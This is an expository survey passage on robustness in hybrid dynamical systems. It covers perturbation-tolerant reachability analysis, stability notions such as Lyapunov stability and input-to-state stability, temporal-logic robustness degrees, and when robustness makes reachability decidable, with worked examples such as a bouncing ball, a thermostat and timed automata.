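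A finite time horizon also changes this result. With δ = 0.001, the ball bounces about 50 times in 100 units of time and keeps about 95% of its speed, so it cannot stop and receive the kick within that time.

The same effect occurs in a timer that resets whenever it reaches a timeout. Moggi and colleagues consider a timeout that should stay at 1 but may shrink by up to δ at each reset. After about 1/δ resets the timeout can be zero, and every combination of timer and timeout values that the model permits is then reachable.

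The result also depends on which perturbations the analyst allows. To keep the analysis on a compact space, Moggi and colleagues allow only perturbations that stay within a chosen outer hybrid system containing the original one. For the ball, they cap the energy above the kick's energy. With a cap of 8, the possible choices give the following results.

| What may deviate, by an arbitrarily small amount | Reachable energies | Greatest height |
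|---|---|---|
| Start only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Start and bounces, which can only lose energy | 0 to 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Start and bounces, which can lose or gain energy | 0 to 8 | 8 |

If the bad set contains all heights of 5 or more, the ball is safe when bounces can only lose energy and unsafe when they can also gain it. The height of 8 in the last row comes only from the cap, so a higher cap would raise it. The middle row is more realistic physically, since a passive ball does not gain energy from the floor, but the analysis reflects this only if the model includes it. Moggi and colleagues therefore suggest that modelling languages should separate hard constraints, which hold even under perturbation, from soft ones, which may be slightly wrong.

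### What fails without compactness

A system whose state consists of a few bounded quantities has a compact state space. An unbounded state space is not compact, but we can often restrict it to a bounded region, as with the cap on the ball's energy. Such a restriction does not work when the state is a function or an infinite sequence. Farjudian and Moggi's examples are the height of a surface as a function of position, probability distributions over infinitely many states, and the solutions of partial differential equations. In such spaces, even a closed and bounded set may not be compact. For example, the space ℓ₂ contains all infinite sequences of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. Let eₙ be the sequence with 1 in place n and 0 everywhere else. All the eₙ have length 1, but any two are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges.

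Without compactness, a robust analysis may not be Scott continuous. For example, testing whether a closed set of real numbers is empty is robust, because fattening an empty set leaves it empty. But the test is not Scott continuous, because the sets [1, ∞), [2, ∞), [3, ∞) and so on are all non-empty while their intersection is empty, so no program can carry out the test from approximations.

A best robust approximation may not exist either. The 2019 counterexample of Moggi and colleagues takes closed subsets of [0, 1] as inputs and gives closed sets of real numbers as outputs. Let A(C) be the set of whole numbers n for which C contains at least one of 1, 0.1, 0.01, …, 10⁻ⁿ. Then A({0.01}) is {2, 3, 4, …} and A([0, 0.001]) is {3, 4, 5, …}, while A({0}) is empty. As the input interval shrinks towards 0, the smallest number in the output grows without bound, but the output never becomes empty.

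A robust analysis that encloses A cannot return the empty set at {0}, because fattening the empty set adds nothing and the output for [0, δ] is never empty. Adding all whole numbers from some k upwards to every output makes A robust, but using k + 1 instead always gives a tighter robust analysis. A best robust analysis enclosing A cannot exist, because it would have to lie inside all of these and would therefore return the empty set at {0}.

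The 2019 results show that a best robust approximation always exists if the output space is compact, or if the input states are all at least some minimum distance apart. If the output space is not compact and some input state is a limit of others, some analyses have none. The results leave open the case in which every input state is isolated but there is no minimum distance, as with the points 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, without 0.

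### Generalised distances and added limit points

An engineer may want to measure imprecision by a pair of numbers, to keep an error in temperature separate from an error in time. *Robust Topology and the Hausdorff-Smyth Monad on Metric Spaces over Continuous Quantales* (Dagnino, Farjudian and Moggi, 2025) lets distances take values in any continuous quantale. A quantale is an ordered collection of values with an operation that plays the role of addition, and pairs of non-negative numbers are one example. The paper defines the robust topology for such distances and constructs a distance between sets, based on how far one set sticks out from another, that gives exactly this topology.

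The distance between sets sometimes needs a different quantale from the distance between points. Dagnino and colleagues give a finite example in which no distance between sets works if it takes its values in the original quantale. Their framework covers many more kinds of imprecision, but it does not make a space compact. It includes ordinary distances as a special case, so the 2019 counterexample still applies.

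Another approach adds limit points to a space until it is compact, analyses the system there, and applies the result to the original space. Farjudian and Moggi construct such a compact space in their 2023 paper, but it has no metric in general, and the construction can lose precision. For the unit ball of ℓ₂, it keeps the same points but uses a weaker notion of convergence, in which the standard basis vectors eₙ converge to 0 because they are eventually 0 in each coordinate. Suppose a system starts at some unknown eₙ and never moves, and 0 is the only bad state. The system is safe with a margin of 1, but closing the starting set in the new space adds 0, which causes a false alarm.

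Bennett and Farjudian (2026), in *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, avoid this loss with a construction by the mathematician Mikhail Gromov. They fix a base point x₀ and represent each state z by the function

h_z(x) = d(x, z) − d(x₀, z),

which records how much further z is from x than from x₀. The new space contains all these functions and their limits. On the real line with base point 0, it adds two points, one for each direction. As z grows towards +∞, h_z(x) tends to −x, and as z falls towards −∞, it tends to x.

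In ℓ₂, with the zero sequence as base point, the functions that represent the eₙ converge to √(1 + ‖x‖²) − 1, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Bennett and Farjudian prove that this function represents no state of ℓ₂. The limit is therefore a new point rather than the state 0, so the false alarm disappears. If the original space has a countable dense subset, as ℓ₂ does, the new space has a metric in which the distance between two states is at most twice the original distance. A small error in the original space therefore stays small in the new one, which is enough to make the resulting verdict robust.

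The new metric can also make distant states look close. Bennett and Farjudian prove that no compactification can preserve all distances if the original space is complete (it has no missing limits) and not compact. For example, the eₙ are √2 apart in ℓ₂ but come arbitrarily close to one another in the new space. Suppose a motionless system starts at some eₙ with n odd, and the eₙ with n even are bad. The two sets have the same new limit point, so every fattening of the starting set in the new space contains bad states. The method then raises a false alarm, so it guarantees a robust approximation but not the best one.

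The method is also limited to spaces in which convergence of the representing functions matches convergence of the states. These include the spaces ℓ_p with 1 < p < ∞, which are defined like ℓ₂ but with pth powers instead of squares. For these spaces, Bennett and Farjudian describe a countable collection of simple sets from which a program could build its approximations. They have not determined when such a description is possible in general, and they leave the question open for the corresponding function spaces L_p, which are common in the study of partial differential equations.

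## What else is called robustness, and how do the notions differ?

A robust analysis tolerates small errors in its input. Control theorists and logicians define robustness in other ways, and a system can meet one definition but not another. For example, a proof that a machine returns to rest after a knock does not show that it can withstand a steady wind.

### Lyapunov stability

Lyapunov stability concerns a state of rest, in which the system remains if nothing disturbs it. A state of rest x* is stable if

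for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every trajectory that starts within δ of x* stays within ε of x* for all time.

The only state reachable from x* is x* itself, so exact reachability is robust at {x*} precisely when x* is stable. Moggi and colleagues use this link to describe their three balls. The ball in the valley is stable, and the one on the hilltop is not. A robust analysis is more general because it can start from any set of states, including states in which the system is moving.

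Many hybrid systems, like the thermostat, keep cycling and never come to rest, so the theory replaces the state of rest with a compact set of states, such as all temperatures from 19 to 21 in both modes. A room that starts at 25 degrees with the heater off cools into this band in about three hours and then stays there. The band is *asymptotically* stable, meaning that it is stable and trajectories starting nearby converge to it. The state 0 of ẋ = −x is also asymptotically stable, because the trajectory starting at x₀ is x(t) = x₀e^(−t).

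Lyapunov's definition of stability allows an error in the initial state but none afterwards. If ẋ = 0, the state never moves, so every state is stable, with δ = ε. But, as with the map that leaves x unchanged, a constant perturbation, however small, eventually moves the state arbitrarily far.

### Input-to-state stability

Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, describes a form of stability that allows for a disturbance w that never stops. A system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if every trajectory satisfies

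|x(t)| ≤ β(|x₀|, t) + γ(‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the greatest size of the disturbance up to time t. The term β depends on the starting state and fades to zero as time passes. The term γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows continuously with the size of the disturbance. The same β and γ must work for all starting states and all bounded disturbances.

Take ẋ = −x + w, where w can vary in any way as long as |w| ≤ 0.1. Multiplying the equation by eᵗ shows that eᵗx changes at the rate eᵗw, and integrating gives

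x(t) = e^(−t)x₀ + ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) w(s) ds.

The integral is at most 0.1(1 − e^(−t)) in size, so

|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x₀| + 0.1.

A state that starts at 1 is therefore within 0.15 of zero after three units of time, and the bound then falls towards 0.1. The limit cannot be smaller, because a constant push of 0.1 moves the state towards 0.1. A state that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 can never leave that interval, so the interval is a robustly invariant set.

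Most nonlinear equations have no explicit solution of this kind. Sontag and Wang proved that a system is ISS exactly when it has an *ISS-Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from rest that falls whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. Here x² is such a function. It changes at the rate 2x(−x + w), which is at most −x² + w², so it falls whenever |x| > |w|.

The definition requires γ to exist but does not limit its size. The system ẋ = −x + 1000w is also ISS, although a disturbance of 0.1 can push its state almost to 100. Sontag left the size open so that the property would still hold after any nonlinear change of variables. To prove safety, however, an engineer needs the actual γ to compare it with the distance to the bad set.

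Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, asks whether a system that always returns to rest when undisturbed must stay bounded under a bounded disturbance. This is true of linear systems but not in general. Sontag gives the example ẋ = −arctan x + w, where w is the disturbance. When w = 0, every trajectory converges to 0, but the pull towards 0 is always weaker than π/2, or about 1.57. The state therefore settles at about 14.1 if w stays at 1.5, but grows forever if w stays at 2, by more than 0.42 per unit of time.

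Sontag describes the same behavior in a robot arm that rotates and extends under a standard tracking controller. The arm settles correctly at any fixed target, but some bounded, moving targets make it resonate, and its motion grows without bound. The arm and the arctan system both have a weaker property, *integral* ISS, in which the bound depends on the disturbance accumulated over time instead of its peak. A strong disturbance therefore has only a limited effect if it ends soon enough.

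### Regularity conditions for hybrid systems

Jumps create a further difficulty, because a tiny error can decide whether a jump happens at all. Goebel and colleagues exclude the worst cases by placing conditions on the flow set C, the flow map F, the jump set D and the jump map G:

- C and D are closed.
- F and G are locally bounded, so velocities and jumps cannot become arbitrarily large near any one state.
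- F and G are outer semicontinuous. If states xᵢ converge to x, and velocities yᵢ allowed at xᵢ converge to y, then y is allowed at x, and the same holds for jumps.
- F(x) is non-empty and convex for every x in C, and G(x) is non-empty for every x in D.

Convexity means that if the velocities 1 and −1 are both allowed, so is every velocity between them. A system that alternates quickly between two velocities in effect moves at their average.

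The thermostat meets all these conditions. If its heater switched on only when the temperature was strictly below 19, D would not be closed, and a room that had cooled to exactly 19 could not cool further, nor could its heater switch on.

Goebel and colleagues show that, under these conditions, the limit of a locally bounded, convergent sequence of solutions is itself a solution. *Autonomous Satellite Rendezvous via Hybrid Feedback Optimization* (2026) notes the practical consequence that, over a finite horizon in time and jumps, errors in C, F, D and G up to some threshold change the trajectories only by a bounded amount.

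Comparing trajectories that jump at different times requires a suitable measure of closeness. Goebel and colleagues drop one ball from height 1 and another from slightly higher, where gravity is 1 and each bounce halves a ball's speed. If the second ball starts at 1.01, it lands 0.007 units of time after the first. Between the two landings, one ball is rising and the other falling, and their velocities differ by up to 2.12. Moving the starting heights closer together shortens this interval but does not reduce the difference in velocity.

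Goebel and colleagues therefore call two trajectories close if each point on one matches a point on the other that comes after the same number of jumps, at nearly the same time and in nearly the same state. By this measure, the velocities of the two balls are within 0.011 of each other until time 2.

The guarantee is that every slightly perturbed solution is close to some exact solution, but an exact solution may have no perturbed solution near it. For example, ẋ = 2√|x| has several solutions from 0, including x = t² and one that stays at 0. From any positive start δ, the only solution is (t + √δ)², which moves away from the one that stays at 0. *Solutions and Reachable Sets of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* notes that simulated trajectories therefore stay near true ones, but a simulator may miss some true trajectories, so it cannot reliably verify safety. The paper gives extra conditions under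 which every exact solution also has a perturbed solution near it.

The finite horizon also matters, because the system ẋ = 0 meets all the regularity conditions but can still drift anywhere over unlimited time when perturbed. Asymptotic stability prevents this drift. According to *Forward Invariance of Sets for Hybrid Dynamical Systems (Part II)* (2020), the regularity conditions guarantee that the asymptotic stability of a compact set is robust to small perturbations.

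The meaning of "robust" here depends on how the perturbation is measured. *Chain transitivity in generalized hybrid dynamics* (2026) distinguishes errors bounded by a constant, which belong to "semi-global practical" robustness, from errors whose bound may depend on the state. For ẋ = −x with an error of up to 0.1, the state is guaranteed only to approach the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. If the error is never more than half of |x|, the state still converges to 0, because it moves towards 0 at a speed of at least |x|/2.

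### Generalised solutions and measurement noise

Many modellers deliberately violate the first regularity condition by letting the system flow everywhere except in the jump set, so that it must jump whenever it enters that set. This can fail badly if the jump set is thin, as Sanfelice, Goebel and Teel show in *A feedback control motivation for generalized solutions to hybrid systems*.

Suppose the thermostat starts its heater only when the sensor reads exactly 19, and the room cools until then. In the exact model, if the room starts at 20 degrees, the heater always starts at 19. Now suppose the sensor is correct until the room reaches 19.0005 degrees and reads 0.001 too low from then on. The reading skips from 19.0005 to 18.9995 and never equals 19, so the heater never starts and the room cools towards the outdoor temperature of 10. An error of a billionth of a degree can have the same effect.

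As the error shrinks to zero, these trajectories converge to one in which the room cools straight through 19. That limit is not a solution of the original model. To include such limits, Sanfelice and colleagues replace C and D by their closures, and the functions f and g that give the velocities and jumps by

f̄(x) = ⋂ cl conv f(B(x, δ) ∩ C) and ḡ(x) = ⋂ cl g(B(x, δ) ∩ D),

where both intersections are over all δ > 0. Here B(x, δ) is the ball of radius δ around x, "cl" adds limit points and "conv" adds averages. The formula resembles the one for the best robust approximation, which also keeps only what remains for every δ, but it changes the system's rules instead of the output of an analysis.

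Solutions of the new system are *generalised solutions* of the old one. In the altered thermostat, C contains every temperature except 19, so its closure also contains 19. When the room is at 19 degrees, the system may now either switch or let the room go on cooling.

Sanfelice and colleagues prove that when f and g are locally bounded, a trajectory is a generalised solution if and only if each finite piece of it is the limit of trajectories of the original system with measurement errors whose maximum size tends to zero. These errors affect every use of the state, including the tests for whether the system may flow or jump. The result also holds when f and g depend on the true state and the noise enters them only through the controller, provided that f and g vary regularly enough with the true state.

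One of their examples is a mobile robot that steers around a circular obstacle. The robot should turn away when it reaches an inner circle and head for its target again when it reaches an outer one. If noise makes the measured position skip the inner circle, the robot crashes into the obstacle. If the measured position skips the outer circle, the robot misses its target. Simulation can produce the same fault without any noise, because a solver that uses discrete time steps can jump over a thin jump set.

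Sanfelice and colleagues expected some resistance to generalised solutions, because closing the sets can make a compulsory jump optional and solutions non-unique. They reply that noise already has these effects in the real system. A designer can often make the jump compulsory again by using a thicker jump set. The original thermostat does this by switching at 19 *or below*, so the sets are closed and the room cannot cool below 19.

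The theorem covers only noise that tends to zero. Regularisation does not change the original thermostat's solutions, and its temperature stays between 19 and 21, but a sensor error of fixed size would still widen that range.

### How far a signal is from breaking a requirement

Logicians start instead from a single recorded or simulated signal and a requirement that it should meet. Engineers can write such requirements in metric temporal logic, using words such as "always", "eventually" and "within 2 units of time". In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) give the example of a signal that must rise above 10 within 2 units of time whenever it drops below −10. They show two signals that meet this requirement, but one barely meets it, and a little noise makes it fail.

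Here, the distance between two signals means the greatest distance between their values at any one time. The *robustness degree* of a signal that meets a requirement is its distance from the set of signals that violate it. For a signal that violates the requirement, the robustness degree is minus the distance to the set of signals that meet it. If a thermostat must always keep the temperature between 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature runs from 19 to 21, the signal's robustness degree is 1. Any signal whose temperature always stays less than one degree away from this one's also meets the requirement.

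The set of violating signals is usually impossible to compute, so Fainekos and Pappas also define an estimate. At each moment, it assigns a statement such as "the temperature is above 20.5" the amount by which the statement holds, or a negative number if it fails. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, while "always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest. Suppose the room must also exceed 20.5 degrees at some point. The highest temperature, 21, exceeds this by 0.5, so the estimate for both requirements together is 0.5.

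The estimate is never larger in absolute value than the true degree, but it can be smaller. In one of the paper's examples, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The nearer end of each range is 1 away from 0, so the estimate is 1. Together the ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so the true degree is 2. The estimate is exact for a signal that meets a requirement built only from "and" and "always", such as the ordinary safety requirement of always avoiding a bad set.

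Fainekos and Pappas also use the margin to draw conclusions from sampled data. Between 19 and 21 degrees, the room's temperature changes by at most 1.1 degrees per hour, so by at most 0.11 degrees between readings taken six minutes apart. If every reading is more than 0.11 degrees inside the safe range, the temperature is also safe between readings. Requirements with time limits need additional conditions on how often readings are taken.

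A margin can also be measured in time rather than value. If the heater must start within ten minutes of a signal and starts after six, the margin is four minutes.

### Good margins and bad starting states

The robustness degree measures how much a signal can change without violating the requirement, but not how much the signal will change if the system starts from a different state. For example, suppose a system with ẋ = x starts at exactly 0, and the state must stay below 1 for 20 units of time. The signal is constantly 0, so its robustness degree is 1. But if the system starts at one millionth, the state passes 1 well within that time. Raising the limit to 100 raises the robustness degree to 100, yet the state still passes the new limit at time 18.4.

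Fainekos and Pappas state the missing condition. If all signals from nearby starting states stay closer to the original signal than its margin, they all meet the requirement. An unstable system can satisfy this condition over a short horizon. For example, the system ẋ = x, which is unstable at 0, goes from 0.1 to 0.272 in one unit of time, so it stays below 0.3 with a margin of 0.028. An error of 0.01 in the start grows to 0.027, just less than the margin, so every start from 0.09 to 0.11 also stays below 0.3 for one unit of time. The start at 0.11 crosses 0.3 at time 1.003, so over a slightly longer horizon some of these starts would fail the requirement.

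*RobTL* (Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini, 2024) presents a logic whose requirements can directly limit the distance between a system's different behaviours, instead of measuring the margin of one signal.

In another usage, a system is robust if its reachability relation does not change under arbitrarily small perturbation. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (Blanc and Bournez, 2023) extends this notion to general discrete, continuous and hybrid systems. Robustness in this sense neither implies nor follows from input-to-state stability (ISS). The system ẋ = −x + w is ISS but, like the halving map, is not robust, because it can get from 1 to 0 only under perturbation. The clock ẋ = 1 is robust, because it can get from x to every later value and to no earlier one, and this remains true if its rate deviates by less than 1. It is not ISS, because it has no state of rest and grows without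 bound.

| Notion | What may deviate | Horizon | What stays close or unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov stability | The starting state, near a state or set of rest | Unlimited | The trajectory stays near rest |
| Input-to-state stability | The starting state, and a bounded disturbance that never stops | Unlimited | The distance from rest stays within a fading term plus a term in the size of the disturbance |
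| Regularity conditions | The starting state, the flow and jump rules, and measurements | Finite time and finitely many jumps | Each perturbed trajectory stays near some exact one |
| Robustness degree | The values of one signal | The time that the requirement covers | The requirement stays true, or stays false |
| Robust analysis | The starting set and, if the analysis takes it as input, the system | Whatever the analysis covers | The output grows only slightly |
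| Robust system | Every step or velocity, by an arbitrarily small amount | Unlimited | Which states the system can reach from which |

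## Does robustness make reachability decidable?

Robustness makes reachability decidable, but only under one definition of robustness and only when the state space is bounded. A reachability question is decidable if a single program can answer it correctly in finitely many steps for every system and every pair of states. No such program exists for hybrid systems in general, even for those with very simple rules. The classic proofs of this rely on infinitely precise numbers, which no machine has.

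### A simple map that can run any program

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every such machine and input, whether the machine will halt. If a class of systems can simulate every Turing machine, a program that decided reachability for the class would also decide halting, so no such program can exist.

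Piecewise affine maps form such a class. A map of this kind divides a region of space into finitely many pieces with flat sides and applies a rule x := Ax + b on each piece, where A and b are fixed and rational. The trick is to store the tape in the digits of two numbers. In Blanc's version, each cell contains the symbol 1, the symbol 3 or a blank, which counts as 0. The number r lists the cell under the head and the cells to its right as digits in base 4. The number l does the same for the cells to the left, starting with the nearest. If the head is on the first of the symbols 1, 3, 1, with only blanks after them, then

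r = 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125.

The size of r shows which symbol is under the head. It is 0 for a blank, between 0.25 and 0.5 for a 1, and between 0.75 and 1 for a 3. If the machine replaces the symbol a with b and moves right, the numbers change by

l := (l + b)/4 and r := 4r − a.

In the example a is 1, so r becomes 0.8125, which is 3/4 + 1/16 and represents the remaining symbols 3, 1. Left moves have similar formulas. Which formula applies depends only on the machine's internal state and the symbols next to the head, so the map needs only finitely many pieces. If the machine erases its tape before it halts, it halts exactly when the map carries the starting point to one known point.

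Flows can compute in the same way. Asarin, Maler and Pnueli proved in 1995 that a point moving through three-dimensional space can simulate a Turing machine, even if its velocity is constant within each of finitely many regions.

### Does this need infinite precision?

The construction encodes an unlimited tape in two numbers between 0 and 1. Changing the hundredth cell from a 1 to a 3 changes r by about 10⁻⁶⁰. Each move to the right multiplies any error in r by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after ten moves to the right.

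Bournez and Campagnolo (2009), in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations*, describe a "folklore conjecture" that undecidability disappears for realistic, imprecise or noisy systems. They add that researchers disagree about what a realistic model of noise is. Whether the conjecture holds therefore depends on how noise is defined.

Fränzle (1999) gave early support for the idea that robustness makes reachability decidable in *Analysis of hybrid systems*. His method tries to prove the safety of hybrid systems with linear or polynomial rules, and it can fail only if their safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Bournez and Campagnolo restate the result as a theorem that safety is decidable for robust systems with a bounded state space. A system is robust in this sense if it is either unsafe or still safe under some noise ε > 0. The theorem holds because a bounded region has room for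 only finitely many points that are all at least ε apart, so noise of size ε leaves only finitely many cases to distinguish.

### Two searches that together decide the question

Asarin and Bouajjani define robustness using pairs of points instead of a bad set. Their limit relation holds between x and y if the ε-perturbed system can reach y from x for every ε > 0. It always includes exact reachability, and a system is robust if the two relations are equal.

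If the exact system can get from x to y, a program can confirm this by running the system until it arrives. If it cannot, the run may go on forever without settling anything. The second search looks for a proof that y is unreachable. It divides the bounded state space into finitely many cells of width δ, and draws an arrow from one cell to another if the map takes some point of the first to within δ of the second. Asarin and Bouajjani prove two facts about the arrows:

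- Every step with noise below δ follows an arrow.
- Every arrow corresponds to a possible step with noise below Cδ, where the constant C does not depend on δ.

If no path of arrows leads from the cell of x to the cell of y, then y is unreachable under noise δ, by the first fact. If y is unreachable under some noise ε, then no such path exists once δ is at most ε/C, by the second. The program therefore tries δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while also running the exact system. In a robust system, either y is reachable or it is unreachable under some noise ε, so one of the two searches must end.

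Under the halving map on the interval from 0 to 1, the point 1 is unreachable from 0, even with noise of 0.1 at every step. Dividing the interval into ten cells of width 0.1 is enough to prove this. The map takes the first cell to the interval from 0 to 0.05 and the second to the interval from 0.05 to 0.1. Both of these intervals are within 0.1 of the first two cells only, so no path from 0 leaves those two cells.

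The identity map leaves every point where it is, so the exact system cannot get from 0 to 1 here either. But each cell now has an arrow to its neighbours, however narrow the cells are, so a path of arrows always leads from 0 to 1. A perturbed system can in fact get from 0 to 1, because under this map even tiny deviations add up without limit.

| Map and question | Exact system | Perturbed system, for every ε | Which search ends |
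|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, from 1 to 1/8 | Reachable | Reachable | The run, after 3 steps |
| Halving, from 0 to 1 | Unreachable | Unreachable for small ε | The cells, at width 0.1 |
| Halving, from 1 to 0 | Unreachable | Reachable | Neither |
| Identity, from 0 to 1 | Unreachable | Reachable | Neither |

The halving map is not robust because of pairs such as (1, 0), but the procedure still answers correctly for (0, 1). In general, it answers every pair on which the two relations agree, and it never gives a wrong answer. But the theorem does not include a test for robustness, so while the program is still running, a user cannot tell whether it will ever stop.

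Every system on a bounded space with undecidable reachability is fragile, but the converse is false. The halving map is fragile, yet its reachability is decidable. For positive x and y, a program can decide whether x reaches y by halving x until it equals y or falls below it, and 0 is reachable only from itself.

Blanc and Bournez found part of the 2001 proof ambiguous because it does not make clear whether an arrow stands for one step or several. They proved the result again for Lipschitz maps on a closed box. A Lipschitz map never multiplies the distance between two points by more than some constant L. They also describe the set that the second search finds. It contains x, excludes y, and is robustly invariant, meaning that it traps the system even under noise ε. For the halving map with noise below 0.1, the numbers from 0 up to but not including 0.2 form such a set, since halving takes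 them below 0.1 and the noise adds less than 0.1. A system is robust exactly when every unreachable pair has such a set for some ε > 0.

Flows need more care because a trajectory may cross the corner of a region almost instantly, leaving almost no time for noise to perturb it. Asarin and Bouajjani therefore record the state only at boundary points from which the exact motion keeps its direction for some minimum time. They also assume a minimum time between visits to the same region, which excludes Zeno behaviour.

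### Noise alone does not help

Asarin and Bouajjani proved that the limit relation itself is undecidable, even though noise destroys the fine digits that store the tape. Their proof begins with a piecewise affine map that simulates a Turing machine and adds a height h, which starts at 2 and never changes under the exact map. They then change two rules so that a state representing a halted machine has no next step, and any state with height 1 or less goes straight to the origin.

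Without noise, the height stays at 2 and the system never reaches the origin. With noise ε, the height can fall by almost ε per step, so the system needs slightly more than 1/ε steps to get down to 1. If the machine runs forever, the system has enough steps however small ε is. If the machine halts after T steps, a small enough ε cannot lower the height to 1 before the system hits the dead end. The origin is therefore reachable for every ε exactly when the machine never halts, which is undecidable.

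A program can confirm every yes answer for exact reachability, but it may run forever when the answer is no. Under noise, the limit relation has the opposite property: a program can confirm every no but may run forever when the answer is yes. In a robust system the two relations are equal, so a program can confirm both kinds of answer, and reachability is decidable.

Random noise changes the result again. Bournez and Campagnolo report that, for some questions about Turing machines under small random noise, no program can confirm either a yes or a no answer in general. Maass and Orponen proved in 1998 that many analog models can compute no more than a machine with finite memory if the noise stays at a fixed level instead of shrinking to zero.

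An engineer can avoid the limit by accepting a gap between two noise levels, δ and ε, where δ is slightly less than ε/(2L + 2). For any map covered by Blanc and Bournez's proof, robust or not, one finite set of cells is then enough to prove either that y is unreachable under noise δ or that it is reachable under noise ε. For the halving map, L is 1/2, so δ is just under a third of ε. Some solvers for hybrid systems rely on the same kind of tolerance.

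### Why "fuzzy" trajectories stay undecidable

In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, Henzinger and Raskin seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They studied rectangular automata, in which each variable can change at any rate within a fixed interval while the mode stays the same. They describe a trajectory by its events and their times. Two trajectories count as less than ε apart if their sequences of events match and each event in one happens less than ε before or after its counterpart in the other.

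In the "fuzzy" version of the problem, a location is robustly reachable only if a tube of trajectories leads to it. A tube is a set that contains, along with each trajectory, all those within some positive distance of it. This excludes behaviour that depends on two events being exactly one second apart, but reachability is still undecidable.

The proof simulates a machine with two counters, which is as powerful as a Turing machine. A delay between 1/2 and 1 stands for the value 0, a delay between 1/4 and 1/2 for the value 1, and so on. The automaton marks each delay with two events, at times d₁ and d₂ after a starting signal. Adding 1 to the counter requires the next two events to come between d₁/2 and d₂/2, while leaving it unchanged requires them to come between d₁ and d₂. For example, after events at 0.6 and 0.9, adding 1 requires the next two to come between 0.30 and 0.45, such as at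 0.33 and 0.42. All the inequalities are strict, so every event can shift slightly. A computation that halts has finitely many events, so it tolerates some positive error, but the allowed windows shrink as it runs, and nobody knows in advance how small they will get.

The two results quantify over ε differently. Henzinger and Raskin count a target as reachable if, for *some* ε > 0, all trajectories within ε of a successful one also succeed. This discards successes that depend on perfect timing, but it does not make it easier to prove that a target is unreachable, which was already the difficult half. Asarin and Bouajjani's limit relation counts a target as reachable if, for *every* ε > 0, some perturbed trajectory gets there. Their robust systems are those in which every unreachable target stays unreachable under some noise, and this makes unreachability provable. Henzinger and Raskin do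 not assume this property. Their construction has a counter that grows without limit, which leads to delays shorter than any given ε, and noise of that size in the dynamics could then make one counter value indistinguishable from the next.

| Question | Can a program always confirm a yes? | Can it always confirm a no? |
|---|---|---|
| Is y reachable in the exact system? | Yes | No |
| Does a whole tube lead to the target? | Yes | No |
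| Is y reachable for every ε > 0, on a bounded space? | No | Yes |
| Is y reachable in a robust system on a bounded space? | Yes | Yes |

Tubes can even make analysis harder. In *Revisiting Digitization, Robustness, and Decidability for Timed Automata*, Ouaknine and Worrell consider whether a timed automaton accepts every sequence of events that happen at whole-number times. This question is decidable for ordinary timed automata but undecidable under the tube definition.

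### Unbounded systems can store memory in size

The theorem about robust systems also needs a bounded state space. On an unbounded space, a system can store a long tape in large numbers that are far apart, instead of in fine digits. Graça and Zhong (2021), in *Robustness of non-computability*, use a smooth map on three-dimensional space that represents each configuration of a Turing machine by three whole numbers. If a state is within 1/4 of one of these points, one step of the map multiplies its error by at most some λ < 1, so the map corrects small errors.

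If λ is 0.5 and noise adds at most 0.1 per step, the error never exceeds 0.2, so the noisy system follows the machine forever. It comes within 1/4 of the halting configuration exactly when the machine halts. For this target, reachability has the same answer with and without noise but is still undecidable. The cell method fails because no finite number of cells covers the space.

Graça and Zhong's own theorem concerns long-run behaviour. They consider the basin of attraction of the map's resting point, which is the set of starting points from which the state converges to it. No program can compute this basin, either for the original map or for any map close enough to it in both values and slopes. The result does not carry over to smooth flows on a closed disc in the plane that point inwards at the edge, because every such flow has others arbitrarily close to it whose basins are computable.

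The bounded case is the relevant one for most engineered systems because temperatures, speeds and joint angles have limits. Encoding a tape of 100 cells in binary would require numbers up to about 10³⁰.

### Clocks that drift

For timed automata, whose only continuous variables are clocks, reachability is decidable even without robustness. A program can group the clock readings into finitely many regions. Two sets of readings are in the same region if they agree on the whole-number part of each clock, which clocks show an exact whole number, and the order of the fractional parts. All readings above the largest number in the guards count as the same. With one clock and guards up to 2, there are six regions: 0, between 0 and 1, 1, between 1 and 2, 2, and above 2.

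But regions describe perfect clocks, and a small drift can add up over many cycles. The earlier two-clock automaton, whose final location becomes reachable when its guards are slightly enlarged, is also sensitive to drift.

If its guards stay exact but clock y runs faster than clock x by a fraction ρ, the starting value of x can fall by about 2ρ per lap, because a lap lasts until y reaches 2 and so ends slightly early by clock x. From x = 1, the system can reach the final location after about 1/(2ρ) laps. If the clocks differ by one part in a million and time is measured in seconds, this takes about 500,000 laps, or eleven and a half days, so a week-long test would end before the system could reach that location.

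Anuj Puri studied timed automata under such vanishingly small perturbations, and his work inspired Asarin and Bouajjani's definition. He proved that the limit relation is decidable for timed automata and showed how to compute a description of it. An analyst can therefore determine whether arbitrarily small drift makes a bad state reachable, even if the automaton is not robust. No program can do this for all piecewise affine maps.

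### What the answer costs

The cell method shows that an answer exists but doesn't limit how much computation is needed to find it. Blanc and Bournez obtain a limit by measuring how much noise a system tolerates. Let n be the number of bits needed to write down x and y. They call a system polynomially robust if, for some fixed polynomial p, noise of size 2^(−p(n)) at every step never changes the answer. If p(n) = 2n, for instance, the system must tolerate noise of about one millionth when n = 10 and about one trillionth when n = 20.

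They prove that reachability is in PSPACE for polynomially robust systems, provided that the map satisfies a Lipschitz condition on a closed box and is quick to compute. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The program's running time has no such limit, and the best known methods for the hardest problems in the class take exponential time.

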